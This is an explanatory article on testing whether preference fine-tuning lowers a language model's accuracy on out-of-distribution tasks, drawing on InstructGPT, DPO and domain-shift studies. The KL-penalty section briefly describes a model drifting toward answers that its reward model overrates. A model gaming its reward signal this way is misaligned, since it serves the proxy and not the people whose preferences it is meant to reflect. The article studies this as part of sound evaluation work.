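# Out-of-distribution accuracy as a test of capability loss after preference fine-tuning

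## What is this check, and why do researchers run it?

Preference fine-tuning is one of the last stages of training a language model. Developers train the model on judgements of which answers are better, usually to make its replies more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. But this training changes the same network that does the model's arithmetic, translation and programming, so it can also lower accuracy on tasks that developers did not intend to affect. To find out whether it has, researchers give the model the same tests before and after preference fine-tuning and compare the results. They use out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, whose questions come from prompts, domains, formats or tasks that the preference data did not represent.

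### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Deciphered* that this simple method produces wide common-sense knowledge, but that capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from doing what a user wants. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. They had picked the prompt to show the problem, but the problem was common enough to need fixing.

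Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Nobody has to define what makes an answer good, but demonstrations are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of such preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first supplied demonstrations for SFT. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that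 people would probably prefer. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

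A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for long enough will drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This KL penalty discourages the language model from moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. For a single answer, the penalty is a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its probability under the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of reward, and an answer whose probability has not changed loses nothing.

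Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO still penalises drift from the reference model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DPO and group relative policy optimization, a relative of PPO that needs less computation, as the standard methods for aligning language models.

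Every preference fine-tuning method starts from an existing version of the model, called the starting checkpoint. This checkpoint is the natural baseline for a before-and-after comparison.

Preference fine-tuning could damage abilities that a model already has. Rafailov and colleagues describe its aim as selecting among a model's behaviours. For example, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but write code like a good programmer. If the training did nothing beyond this selection, the model's underlying knowledge would remain intact. However, OpenAI reported that the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and had limited capacity to teach the model anything new. Most of a model's abilities therefore come from pretraining, which leaves many that fine-tuning could disturb.

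### Benchmarks, accuracy and the basic difference

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. HellaSwag, a typical benchmark, tests everyday common sense. Each item describes the start of a scene, such as people water-skiing behind a boat, and offers four continuations, one of which is right, so blind guessing would score about 25%.

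Some benchmarks have open-ended answers and need a different score. DROP, a reading test, pairs passages with questions that require counting or comparing. One sample item gives the age structure of a city's population and asks which age group was the second largest; the reference answer is "25 to 44". Researchers score DROP by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference. For translation, they often use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. People loosely call all of these scores "accuracy" and compare them in the same way, but a one-point rise in F1 doesn't necessarily mean the model answered one percent more of the questions correctly.

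The basic quantity is a subtraction, made separately for each test that the training did not target:

difference = accuracy after preference fine-tuning − accuracy of the starting checkpoint

A negative result is a score drop. The following numbers are invented, for a model whose developers fine-tuned it on preferences between chat replies.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After training | Difference (points) |
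|---|---|---|---|
| New chat prompts (replies that judges accept) | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| School arithmetic | 72% | 66% | −6 |
| Reading comprehension | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| Short programming exercises | 45% | 41% | −4 |

The chat prompts are in-distribution because, although new to the model, they come from the same kind of source as the preference data. The training clearly succeeded on these prompts, but scores on the other tests fell by an average of 3 points. A developer who averaged all four rows would report a gain of 2 points, which would hide the losses in arithmetic and programming. Researchers therefore report OOD tests separately from the target, and preferably one by one, because in an average the gain in reading comprehension would offset part of the loss in arithmetic.

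### The alignment tax and InstructGPT

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for general capability that a model loses when it is trained to behave as wanted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), an early discussion of the idea, examined whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless would reduce its performance elsewhere. It tested two interventions lighter than preference fine-tuning. One was a long prompt that showed the model how an assistant should behave, and the other was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had been given such a prompt. Neither reduced the performance of large models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the formatting of the questions changed the scores more than the prompt did. The paper is useful for the idea of a tax and for an early warning about measurement,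 but it does not estimate how much capability is lost through RLHF or DPO.

Ouyang and colleagues supplied that kind of estimate a few months later with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest, 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, so the training worked very well on its target. But when the researchers trained with PPO alone, scores fell on several public datasets. They singled out HellaSwag, DROP, French-to-English translation and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on these datasets when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

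| Benchmark and score | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The PPO model scored lower than GPT-3 by about 3 points on HellaSwag, 7 on DROP, 13 on translation and 18 on SQuAD. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the figures are not a guide to how much current systems lose. They mattered because they quantified a practical worry raised by Ouyang and colleagues, who argued that a large loss in capability would give people a reason to use less aligned but more capable models.

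The last column shows the researchers' remedy, PPO-ptx. At each update, they computed the usual PPO gradient, which is the direction to move the parameters for more reward. They added to it 27.8 times a second gradient, which made ordinary pretraining text more probable, so the model kept training on its old task while it learned the new one. This doubled the training time, but labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

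With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx restored SQuAD performance to GPT-3's level, raised HellaSwag performance above it, and recovered most of the loss on DROP and translation. Without examples, the recovery was less consistent. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model only 15.2. The phrase "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract is fair for some of these tests but generous for DROP without examples.

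Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, strengthening the KL penalty. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its default, but performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text restored performance on both datasets for the same model once its coefficient reached about 20. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, a 2026 technical account, credits the KL penalty with preserving pretrained capabilities. The result from Ouyang and colleagues covers only one small model and two datasets, but it shows that the penalty does not guarantee against losses outside the training prompts, so developers need to measure those losses even when they use it.

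### Three inferences behind a claim of capability loss

Concluding from a table of scores that preference fine-tuning damaged a model requires three inferences: that the score fell, that the ability fell, and that preference fine-tuning caused the fall.

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, so any claim that a score fell has to account for chance. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the task is to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. With worked examples, accuracy was 79.8% for the largest GPT-3 and 65.4% for the PPO model of the same size. The test had only 104 questions, so this seemingly large gap amounts to 15 of them, and another 104 questions might have produced a noticeably different gap.

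A model can keep an ability even when its score has really dropped. In the same experiments, the largest PPO model gave answers that were both true and informative 75.2% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When the researchers added an instruction before the questions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the figure fell to 58.8%. The model's parameters were identical in both runs, so it cannot have lost any knowledge; it declined to answer more often. Preference fine-tuning can similarly make a model more cautious or more talkative, which lowers its score on a benchmark designed for short, direct answers. In the DROP example above, a full sentence ending in "25 to 44" would be correct but would still lose a good part of its F1 score.

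How much of a capability loss is attributed to preference fine-tuning depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues reported regressions relative to GPT-3, but GPT-3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning with PPO began. On HellaSwag with worked examples, the PPO model scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the SFT model. On DROP without examples, the score had already fallen from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT, so most of the loss occurred before any reinforcement learning. On SQuAD with worked examples, the SFT model scored 4 points below GPT-3 and the PPO model scored another 14 points lower, so most of the loss occurred after SFT.

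Even this comparison is not exact. The SFT models in the table were trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, whereas PPO started from separate SFT models trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The paper's main results don't include scores for those starting models. Isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning has since become harder, because it is now often one stage among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers instruction tuning, rejection sampling (training on the answers that a reward model scores highest), reinforcement learning and distillation, as well as direct methods such as DPO. If a researcher compares a published base model with the finished assistant, the difference reflects all the stages combined. Measuring the preference stage's share requires a copy of the model saved just before that stage.

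## Which tasks count as out of distribution for a preference-tuned model?

Whether a test is out of distribution (OOD), and how far, depends on the preference data used to tune the model. TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, is in-distribution for a model tuned on judgements about Reddit summaries but OOD for a model trained on general instructions.

### Four distances from the preference data

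When developers tune a model on preferences between helpful chat replies, the test closest to the training data uses held-out preference pairs, which come from the same collection of chat prompts and judgements but were not used in training. Researchers can check whether the model gives the preferred reply the higher probability, or let judges compare its new replies with those of the starting checkpoint. Worse results on either measure would mean that the training had failed at its own target, perhaps because the model memorised its examples, but would be little evidence about the model's other abilities.

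The same task in a new domain is somewhat further from the training data. If the chat data contain many requests to summarise forum posts, summarising news articles is a suitable test. If the model's news summaries get worse after tuning, this would suggest that it has learned habits that suit forum posts but harm news summaries. If they improve, but less than its forum summaries, the training has transferred poorly without reducing the model's ability to summarise news.

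A test can also require the same skill as the tuning data but a different answer format. Preferred answers in chat data tend to be full sentences, whereas a sentiment test may accept only the label "positive" or "negative". If accuracy falls on such a test, the model may have become worse at recognising sentiment, or it may recognise sentiment as well as before but put the label in a sentence that the scoring rule rejects.

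The tasks furthest from the training distribution are unrelated ones, such as translation for a model whose chat data contain none. A fall in accuracy there is the most direct sign of an alignment tax, because nothing in the preference data trained the model to translate differently. The classic example is the drop in French-to-English translation that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT. Researchers still have to rule out that the score fell only because the format of the output changed.

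Many real benchmarks differ from the preference data in several ways at once. Multiple-choice medical questions, for example, are new to a chat model in both domain and answer format, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy. The result is easier to interpret if each change is tested separately, using medical questions with free answers and everyday questions with multiple-choice answers.

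### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers who study robustness usually mean the same task with shifted inputs. They ask how well a skill learned on one kind of input carries over to another, and often report a generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = score on familiar inputs − score on shifted inputs

Both scores come from the same trained model. Studies of the alignment tax, including Lin and colleagues' work on forgetting during RLHF, mainly use different tasks and report how scores change from before fine-tuning to after it.

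A model's generalisation gap, the difference between its accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, can grow even when its accuracy on shifted inputs improves. Suppose a model scores 60% on familiar inputs and 50% on shifted ones before preference fine-tuning, then 80% and 55% afterwards. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25. A large gap is therefore not evidence of capability loss unless accuracy on shifted inputs also fell.

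### The example from image classification

The best-known case of an in-distribution gain with an OOD loss comes from computer vision. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted pretrained image networks to classification tasks by full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and by linear probing, which trains only the last layer, called the head. The head assigns a class using numerical features that the earlier layers, frozen in linear probing, compute from the image.

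The researchers then tested the classifiers on six sets of images like those in training and ten shifted sets. In one shifted test, classifiers trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe. In another, classifiers trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, paintings and clip art. The table shows average accuracy in percent for each group of test sets.

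| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than linear probing on familiar images and 7 points less accurate on shifted ones. Excluding the sketch dataset, where it trailed by 24 points on shifted images, would reduce that deficit to about 5 points. Full fine-tuning also did worse on the familiar sketches, so that dataset doesn't show a trade-off. Full fine-tuning did better on the two shifted datasets designed to closely resemble the original images.

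Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call feature distortion. An invented example with two input numbers, a and b, illustrates their argument. Suppose the correct output is always 2a + 2b and the pretrained feature is a + b, so a head that doubles the feature gives the correct output for every input. In every training example, b is zero. Linear probing learns this head. Full fine-tuning, starting from a head of zero and moving in very small steps, changes the head and the feature together until the training errors vanish. By then the feature is about 1.6a + b and the head multiplies it by 1.25, so the output is about 2a + 1.25b, which is wrong whenever b is not zero.

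The result, 2a + 1.25b, fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever b is not zero. Training did not change the feature's weight on b, because b was zero in every training example. The head adapted to the feature's new weight on a, but it applies the same multiplier to the unchanged weight on b, which causes the error.

This explanation applies only when the pretrained features are good and the distribution shift is large. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network on one of the animal datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the shifted images (71% versus 66%).

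The study is only partly useful as a model for preference fine-tuning. It compares two ways of training rather than one network before and after, because the pretrained network has no head for the new classes. The distortion also depends on starting with an untrained head, whereas a language model enters preference fine-tuning with a working output layer. That is closer to the table's third row, where the researchers trained the head first and got the best results on both kinds of image. Language models may well show the same pattern of a gain with a hidden loss, but not necessarily through this mechanism.

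### Preference-tuned models on shifted inputs

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the robustness of language models. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and 64,000 comparisons for the reward model. They then applied PPO to the SFT model. The in-distribution test used TL;DR posts, and the OOD test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

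The second task, following instructions, used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project and three tests. One test consisted of newly generated instructions of the same kind as the training data. AlpacaEval gathers instructions from several other datasets, and Sequential Instructions contains requests with multiple steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score was the percentage of comparisons the model won.

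The PPO models beat the SFT models on every test, both in and out of distribution. Each PPO model started from an SFT model, so this is a before-and-after comparison, and OOD performance improved after PPO. The generalisation gap was similar for SFT and PPO on news summaries and AlpacaEval, but clearly smaller for PPO on Sequential Instructions, the most difficult shift for instruction following.

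The reward model may help to explain why the gains carried over to news. It matched human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. People agree with one another less about the news summaries, so noisier human labels may account for some of this small drop. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model plausibly lost no real accuracy on news. If so, it had learned something about good summaries in general.

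The gains came with a loss of diversity that a win rate does not measure. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs, the PPO model's summaries of a given text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and diversity. A benchmark that scores one answer per question would not detect this loss, which matters for story writing and for any method that generates many attempts and picks the best.

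*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the shift from Reddit to news with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It added a shift between closer domains, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and a safety test with a shift from cybercrime to violence. Besides PPO, DPO and GRPO, it tested KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term and needs no reference model.

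GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and answers against references. Two of the results show how the generalisation gap can mislead someone looking for capability loss. The table gives percentage win rates for models whose SFT and preference data both came from the familiar domain.

| Model and task | Stage | Familiar | Shifted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Reddit to news summaries | SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
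| Llama, Reddit to news summaries | SFT, then DPO | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 |
| OLMo, engineering to cooking questions | SFT | 61.30 | 64.35 | −3.05 |
| OLMo, engineering to cooking questions | SFT, then ORPO | 53.34 | 48.08 | 5.26 |

DPO doubled Llama's gap because the model's win rate rose by 26 points on Reddit but by only 2 on news, and the rise on news may be chance. ORPO left OLMo with a gap of only 5 points, but OLMo's win rate on cooking questions fell by 16 points. A reader who checked only the gap, in the last column, would worry about Llama rather than OLMo.

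Gaps also depend on the tests themselves. Before any fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was already 29 points lower on news than on Reddit, while OLMo's win rates differed by less than 3 points. On the safety test, the base OLMo model responded safely to 36% of the cybercrime prompts and 48% of the violence prompts, so it did better on violence, the shifted domain that was supposed to be harder.

A model's answers can also change while its win rate stays steady. Karouzos and colleagues describe asking a model trained on engineering questions why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. It answered at length about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. Automated judges frequently accepted such answers as helpful, though a cook might have wanted an answer about gravy. The judge agreed with individual human annotators on 62% to 80% of the items checked, about as often as the annotators agreed with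 each other.

The same study tried to repair the transfer to news by having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the preferred answers for the new domain. DPO on this synthetic data raised the smaller Llama model's win rate on news to 78.5%. The adaptation worked, but news was no longer OOD for that model, so the result doesn't measure robustness. The summaries also became much less varied. A measure of how much summaries of the same article differ in meaning was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences and 0.07 after DPO on the synthetic preferences.

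An overall win rate combines several qualities, and a distribution shift may affect some more than others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student research workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) therefore scored factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity separately, where proactivity means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. They started with a LLaMA-7B model that had undergone SFT on instructions, then trained it with each preference method on a mixture of instruction and safety data.

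The paper's clearest numbers are for false acceptance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so its held-out prompts are the in-distribution test, and BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are the out-of-distribution tests. The table gives percentages at a low sampling temperature, which makes the model's output less random.

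| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

Every preference method reduced false acceptance on all three sets, and the benefit of DPO and PPO carried over best. ORPO cut the rate on DataAdvisor by almost half, from the SFT model's 91% to 50%, though its rate on the familiar set was only 7%. The SFT model's training contained no dedicated safety data, so even PKU-SafeRLHF was not in-distribution for it, yet its rate still ranged from 17% to 91% across the sets. Much of the difference between the sets must therefore come from the prompts and not from their distance to the training data, so a higher rate on a set labeled out-of-distribution may not be due to the shift.

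Janiak and colleagues report that DPO and KTO had the best factuality on shifted data. But on AlpacaEval at low temperature, KTO's gap was 12.5 points, DPO's was 14.6 and the SFT model's was 14.1, so the advantage over SFT was small for KTO and absent for DPO. For Reddit summaries, the researchers switched from a judge that compared answers with references to a classifier that detects unsupported claims. The gap between instructions and summaries is therefore a difference between scores on two scales, and its size has no clear meaning.

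These three studies cover OOD in the robustness sense well. They don't test the tasks furthest from the tuning data, such as translation or arithmetic for a chat model, so they cannot rule out an alignment tax on those tasks.

### Why the label is uncertain for language models

Kumar and colleagues knew exactly which images they had used for fine-tuning. Researchers often know much less about what a language model was trained on, and even if a task is absent from the preference data, the model may have been trained on it at another stage.

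Pretraining data is the largest unknown, because many developers do not disclose it. Popular benchmarks have been on the public web for years, so part of the starting checkpoint's score may come from memorised answers. If preference fine-tuning makes the model less able to recall those answers, its score will be lower after fine-tuning even though its skill is unchanged.

SFT data can also make it unclear whether a task is OOD. When Karouzos and colleagues mixed news summaries into Llama's SFT data and kept the DPO preferences from Reddit, the win rate on news was 68.5%, compared with 38.3% without the news summaries. News was OOD relative to the preference data in both cases. A claim about OOD performance should therefore specify which training stage's data the test falls outside.

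Benchmark questions that end up in the fine-tuning mixture make the capability loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a starting checkpoint answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and its accuracy on questions it has never seen falls to 66% after training. If 60 of the 1,000 questions were in the training mixture and the model now gets all of them right, its measured accuracy will be about 68%, a drop of 2 points instead of 4.

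Data replay, the remedy used in PPO-ptx, makes OOD scores harder to interpret even when nothing has leaked. A model trained on general text during preference fine-tuning is still getting training in some of the abilities that the OOD tests measure. A stable translation score would then show that preference training and replay together preserved translation, but not that preference training was harmless by itself.

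Safety tests pose a particular problem, because developers of safety datasets try to cover every kind of harm. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to find a safety dataset that is clearly OOD.

### Overlap audits and unseen suites

An overlap audit compares the test questions with the training data. The simplest version searches for shared runs of words, called n-grams. An auditor might flag a question if more than half of its words fall within eight-word runs that also occur in a single training example. Short runs produce false alarms from stock phrases, while long runs miss lightly edited copies. To catch paraphrases and translations, auditors can compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and inspect the training examples closest to each question by hand. They can then remove the matching examples before training, or report accuracy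 with and without the affected questions.

Searching the training data for copied test questions does not show whether the data contain the same task. To check this, Janiak and colleagues counted the prompts in their instruction data that asked for summaries. These made up 0.7% of the prompts and mostly involved formal articles, while the test used informal Reddit posts. The test therefore measures performance in a new domain on a task the model had practiced very little, rather than on an unrelated task. Such a count is more informative than the label "OOD" alone, and researchers can do the same for answer formats.

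Both kinds of audit require access to the data. Researchers can instead write new questions, as Kirk and colleagues did for their in-distribution test. They generated new instructions with the same procedure that produced the training set, because the old ones might have been used to train or select the existing models.

A test can also lose its independence through model selection. Developers try many data mixtures and settings, and if they keep whichever scores best on a benchmark, they fit their choices to that benchmark even though the model never trains on it. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect. In their main experiment, they chose settings by accuracy on familiar images and used the shifted images only for the final evaluation. When they instead used accuracy on the shifted images to choose the settings and when to stop training, average accuracy on those images rose from 59.3%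 to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probing. A two-point gain would be enough to hide many of the losses that studies of preference fine-tuning look for.

Some developers divide their benchmarks into a development suite, which guides their choices, and an unseen suite, which they don't use until the recipe is final. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe it released in 2024. It paired the two suites by skill so that it could check, for example, whether gains on the mathematics tests used for tuning carried over to a mathematics test it had not used.

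"Unseen" here means that developers have not used the suite to make decisions about the model's training recipe. The questions may still be public and may have appeared in the pretraining data, so an unseen suite still needs an overlap audit. Once developers change the recipe in response to the results, the suite has become part of development, and they need a new one to test the next version of the model.

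## How is a before-and-after comparison set up and scored?

A fair comparison needs two models that differ only in preference fine-tuning and are tested the same way. Researchers have to make most decisions before seeing any scores.

In a small worked example from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to work with the reports that US companies file with their regulator. In most of the 647 preference pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without its figures and dates. In the rest, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In extraction, the model copies a company's stock symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage. In tool calling, it writes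 a structured request to a tool. In routing, it sorts a query into one of five categories and answers with only that category's label.

### The starting checkpoint

The baseline should be the checkpoint where preference fine-tuning starts, because a comparison with the pretrained base also includes the effects of SFT, as the InstructGPT scores showed. Suppose a base model scores 70% on arithmetic, SFT lowers this to 64%, and DPO raises it to 65%. Compared with the base, DPO seems to have lowered the score by 5 points, when it actually raised it by one. The wrong baseline can also hide a loss. Suppose the base scores only 30% on routing because it rarely answers with a bare label, SFT raises the score to 90%, and DPO lowers it to 70%. A comparison with the base then shows a 40-point gain, even though DPO lowered the score by 20 points.

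Yuan's routing results may be a real case of a loss that a comparison with the base model would hide. The SFT data contained routing labels, and accuracy fell from 93.75% before DPO to an average of 63.6% after it. Yuan does not report the base model's accuracy, but it could well have been below 63.6% without training on those labels. The drop is only weak evidence about the loss of abilities from pretraining, because the model had been trained on routing one stage earlier.

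### Tasks and test conditions

Researchers should choose the tasks before they see results. With twenty benchmarks, scores on a few will probably rise or fall by chance, and someone who selects from them afterwards can support almost any conclusion. The tasks should vary in their distance from the preference data. They should also include a test of the target behaviour, because stable OOD scores mean little if the training had no effect.

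Each task also needs a starting score that has room to rise and fall. A model that scores 26% on four-option questions can barely drop, since guessing gives 25%. In Yuan's tool-calling test, the starting checkpoint answered 158 of the 160 questions correctly, so DPO could raise the score by at most two questions.

Yuan wrote down the tasks, scoring rules and main criteria before the decisive runs, and reported a prediction that turned out to be wrong. This makes selective reporting less likely but does not rule it out, because two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan had largely seen, and no outside record confirms the dates of the plan. Yuan also recorded how far the preference data covered each task. Tool calling had 171 training pairs, and extraction and routing had none. But at least 81 of the extraction questions were about a company and report section that also appeared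 together in the preference data, so familiarity may help explain why extraction held up.

The next step is to hold the test conditions constant. Both models should receive the same questions in the same chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), with the same limit on answer length and the same rule for extracting the answer. An extraction rule that suits only one model's style can create a false drop in accuracy. Yuan checked that the software divided all 6,024 test and preference texts into identical tokens for both models.

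The before and after tests must also use the same decoding method, which is how the model chooses each next token. Yuan used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so its answers are nearly repeatable. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is closer to how many people use chat models but requires several runs. Numerical precision can matter too. Yuan found that DPO's measured separation between preferred and rejected answers was up to 3.4 times as large with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits as with 16-bit weights.

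Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair, because a base model may need worked examples to understand the format, while an assistant can follow a plain instruction. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore gave base models worked examples and directly asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step. When they instead used the assistant-style prompt on base models specialised in code or mathematics, the apparent losses were much larger, mainly because the models buried their answers in code.

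If the two models get different prompts, part of any change in the score may come from the prompt. Using an SFT checkpoint as the starting model largely avoids this problem, because both models can then follow the same chat prompt.

### Checkpoints along the run

A single test at the end shows how much the score changed but not when. Yuan saved the model at five points. Apart from an early one at step 20 and the last at step 180, the saves depended on the preference margin, which measures how far DPO has separated preferred from rejected answers:

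margin = 0.5 × (change in log-probability per token of the preferred answer − the same change for the rejected answer)

Both changes are measured from the starting checkpoint, so the margin begins at zero. The table gives the routing results in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Training step | Margin | Correct label | No valid label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
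| 24–30 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 84–98 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 180 | 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Average accuracy reached its lowest recorded value about halfway through training and then rose by 5 points. Around the low point, the model had begun to invent labels, such as one for a company's total revenues in a particular quarter. It later did this less often, but it put more and more queries into the wrong category. A developer who saw only the average might be misled into expecting further training to repair the damage.

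The model had already lost almost 9 of the eventual 30 points by step 20, when the margin was still small. Yuan points out that training began at the full learning rate, without the usual gradual increase, so some of this early loss may come from the abrupt start.

Researchers should choose the checkpoint for the main result in advance, because the best of five will usually look better than one chosen beforehand. Yuan, for example, had settled on step 180. The other checkpoints are also useful for comparing two methods. If one method changes the model faster, comparing them after equal numbers of steps partly measures speed, so it is fairer to compare their losses in out-of-distribution accuracy at points where they have made equal gains on the target.

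### Control arms

Even with the right baseline, a drop in accuracy might come from further training on the same material rather than from the preference method. To separate the two, researchers can train a second copy of the starting checkpoint as a control, using supervised training on only the preferred answers for the same number of steps.

Suppose the starting checkpoint scores 70% on a reading test, the DPO model scores 66%, and the control, trained only to imitate the preferred answers, scores 67%. The DPO model loses 4 points and the control loses 3, so only the remaining point would be attributable to the use of rejected answers and the rest of the DPO objective.

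The control can also do worse than the preference-tuned model. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of several model families and training methods, found substantially more forgetting after instruction fine-tuning than after preference optimisation, and that DPO sometimes recovered part of an earlier loss of capability.

DPO and supervised training can change a model by different amounts in the same number of steps. DPO processes two answers per prompt where supervised training processes one, and developers often use different learning rates for the two methods. It therefore helps to report how far each model's output probabilities have moved from the starting checkpoint, measured, for example, by KL divergence.

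The choice of control matters in Yuan's study because the training objective combined DPO with a supervised term that rewarded imitation of the preferred answer. At least 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less probable, but this may not have caused the routing loss, because the supervised term was changing the same parameters. Yuan acknowledges that the experiment needs an arm without the supervised term. An arm with only that term would also help.

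### Absolute and relative change

Researchers can report the absolute change in score, in percentage points, or the relative change, as a share of the starting score. The choice can alter the conclusion. In this invented example, the science test has four options per question.

| Test | Before | After | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History facts | 70% | 75% | +5 points | +7% |
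| Reading | 80% | 84% | +4 points | +5% |
| Science | 40% | 35% | −5 points | −12.5% |
| Hard mathematics | 10% | 6% | −4 points | −40% |

Average accuracy is 50% both before and after fine-tuning, so the average absolute change is zero. The average relative change is a loss of about 10%, mostly because the mathematics score started low. Neither average shows that the model now solves 6 hard problems in 100 instead of 10.

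For multiple-choice tests, even the relative change can understate a loss. Guessing would give 25% on the science test, so the model fell from 15 points above chance to 10. It lost a third of its advantage over guessing, although its accuracy fell by only an eighth.

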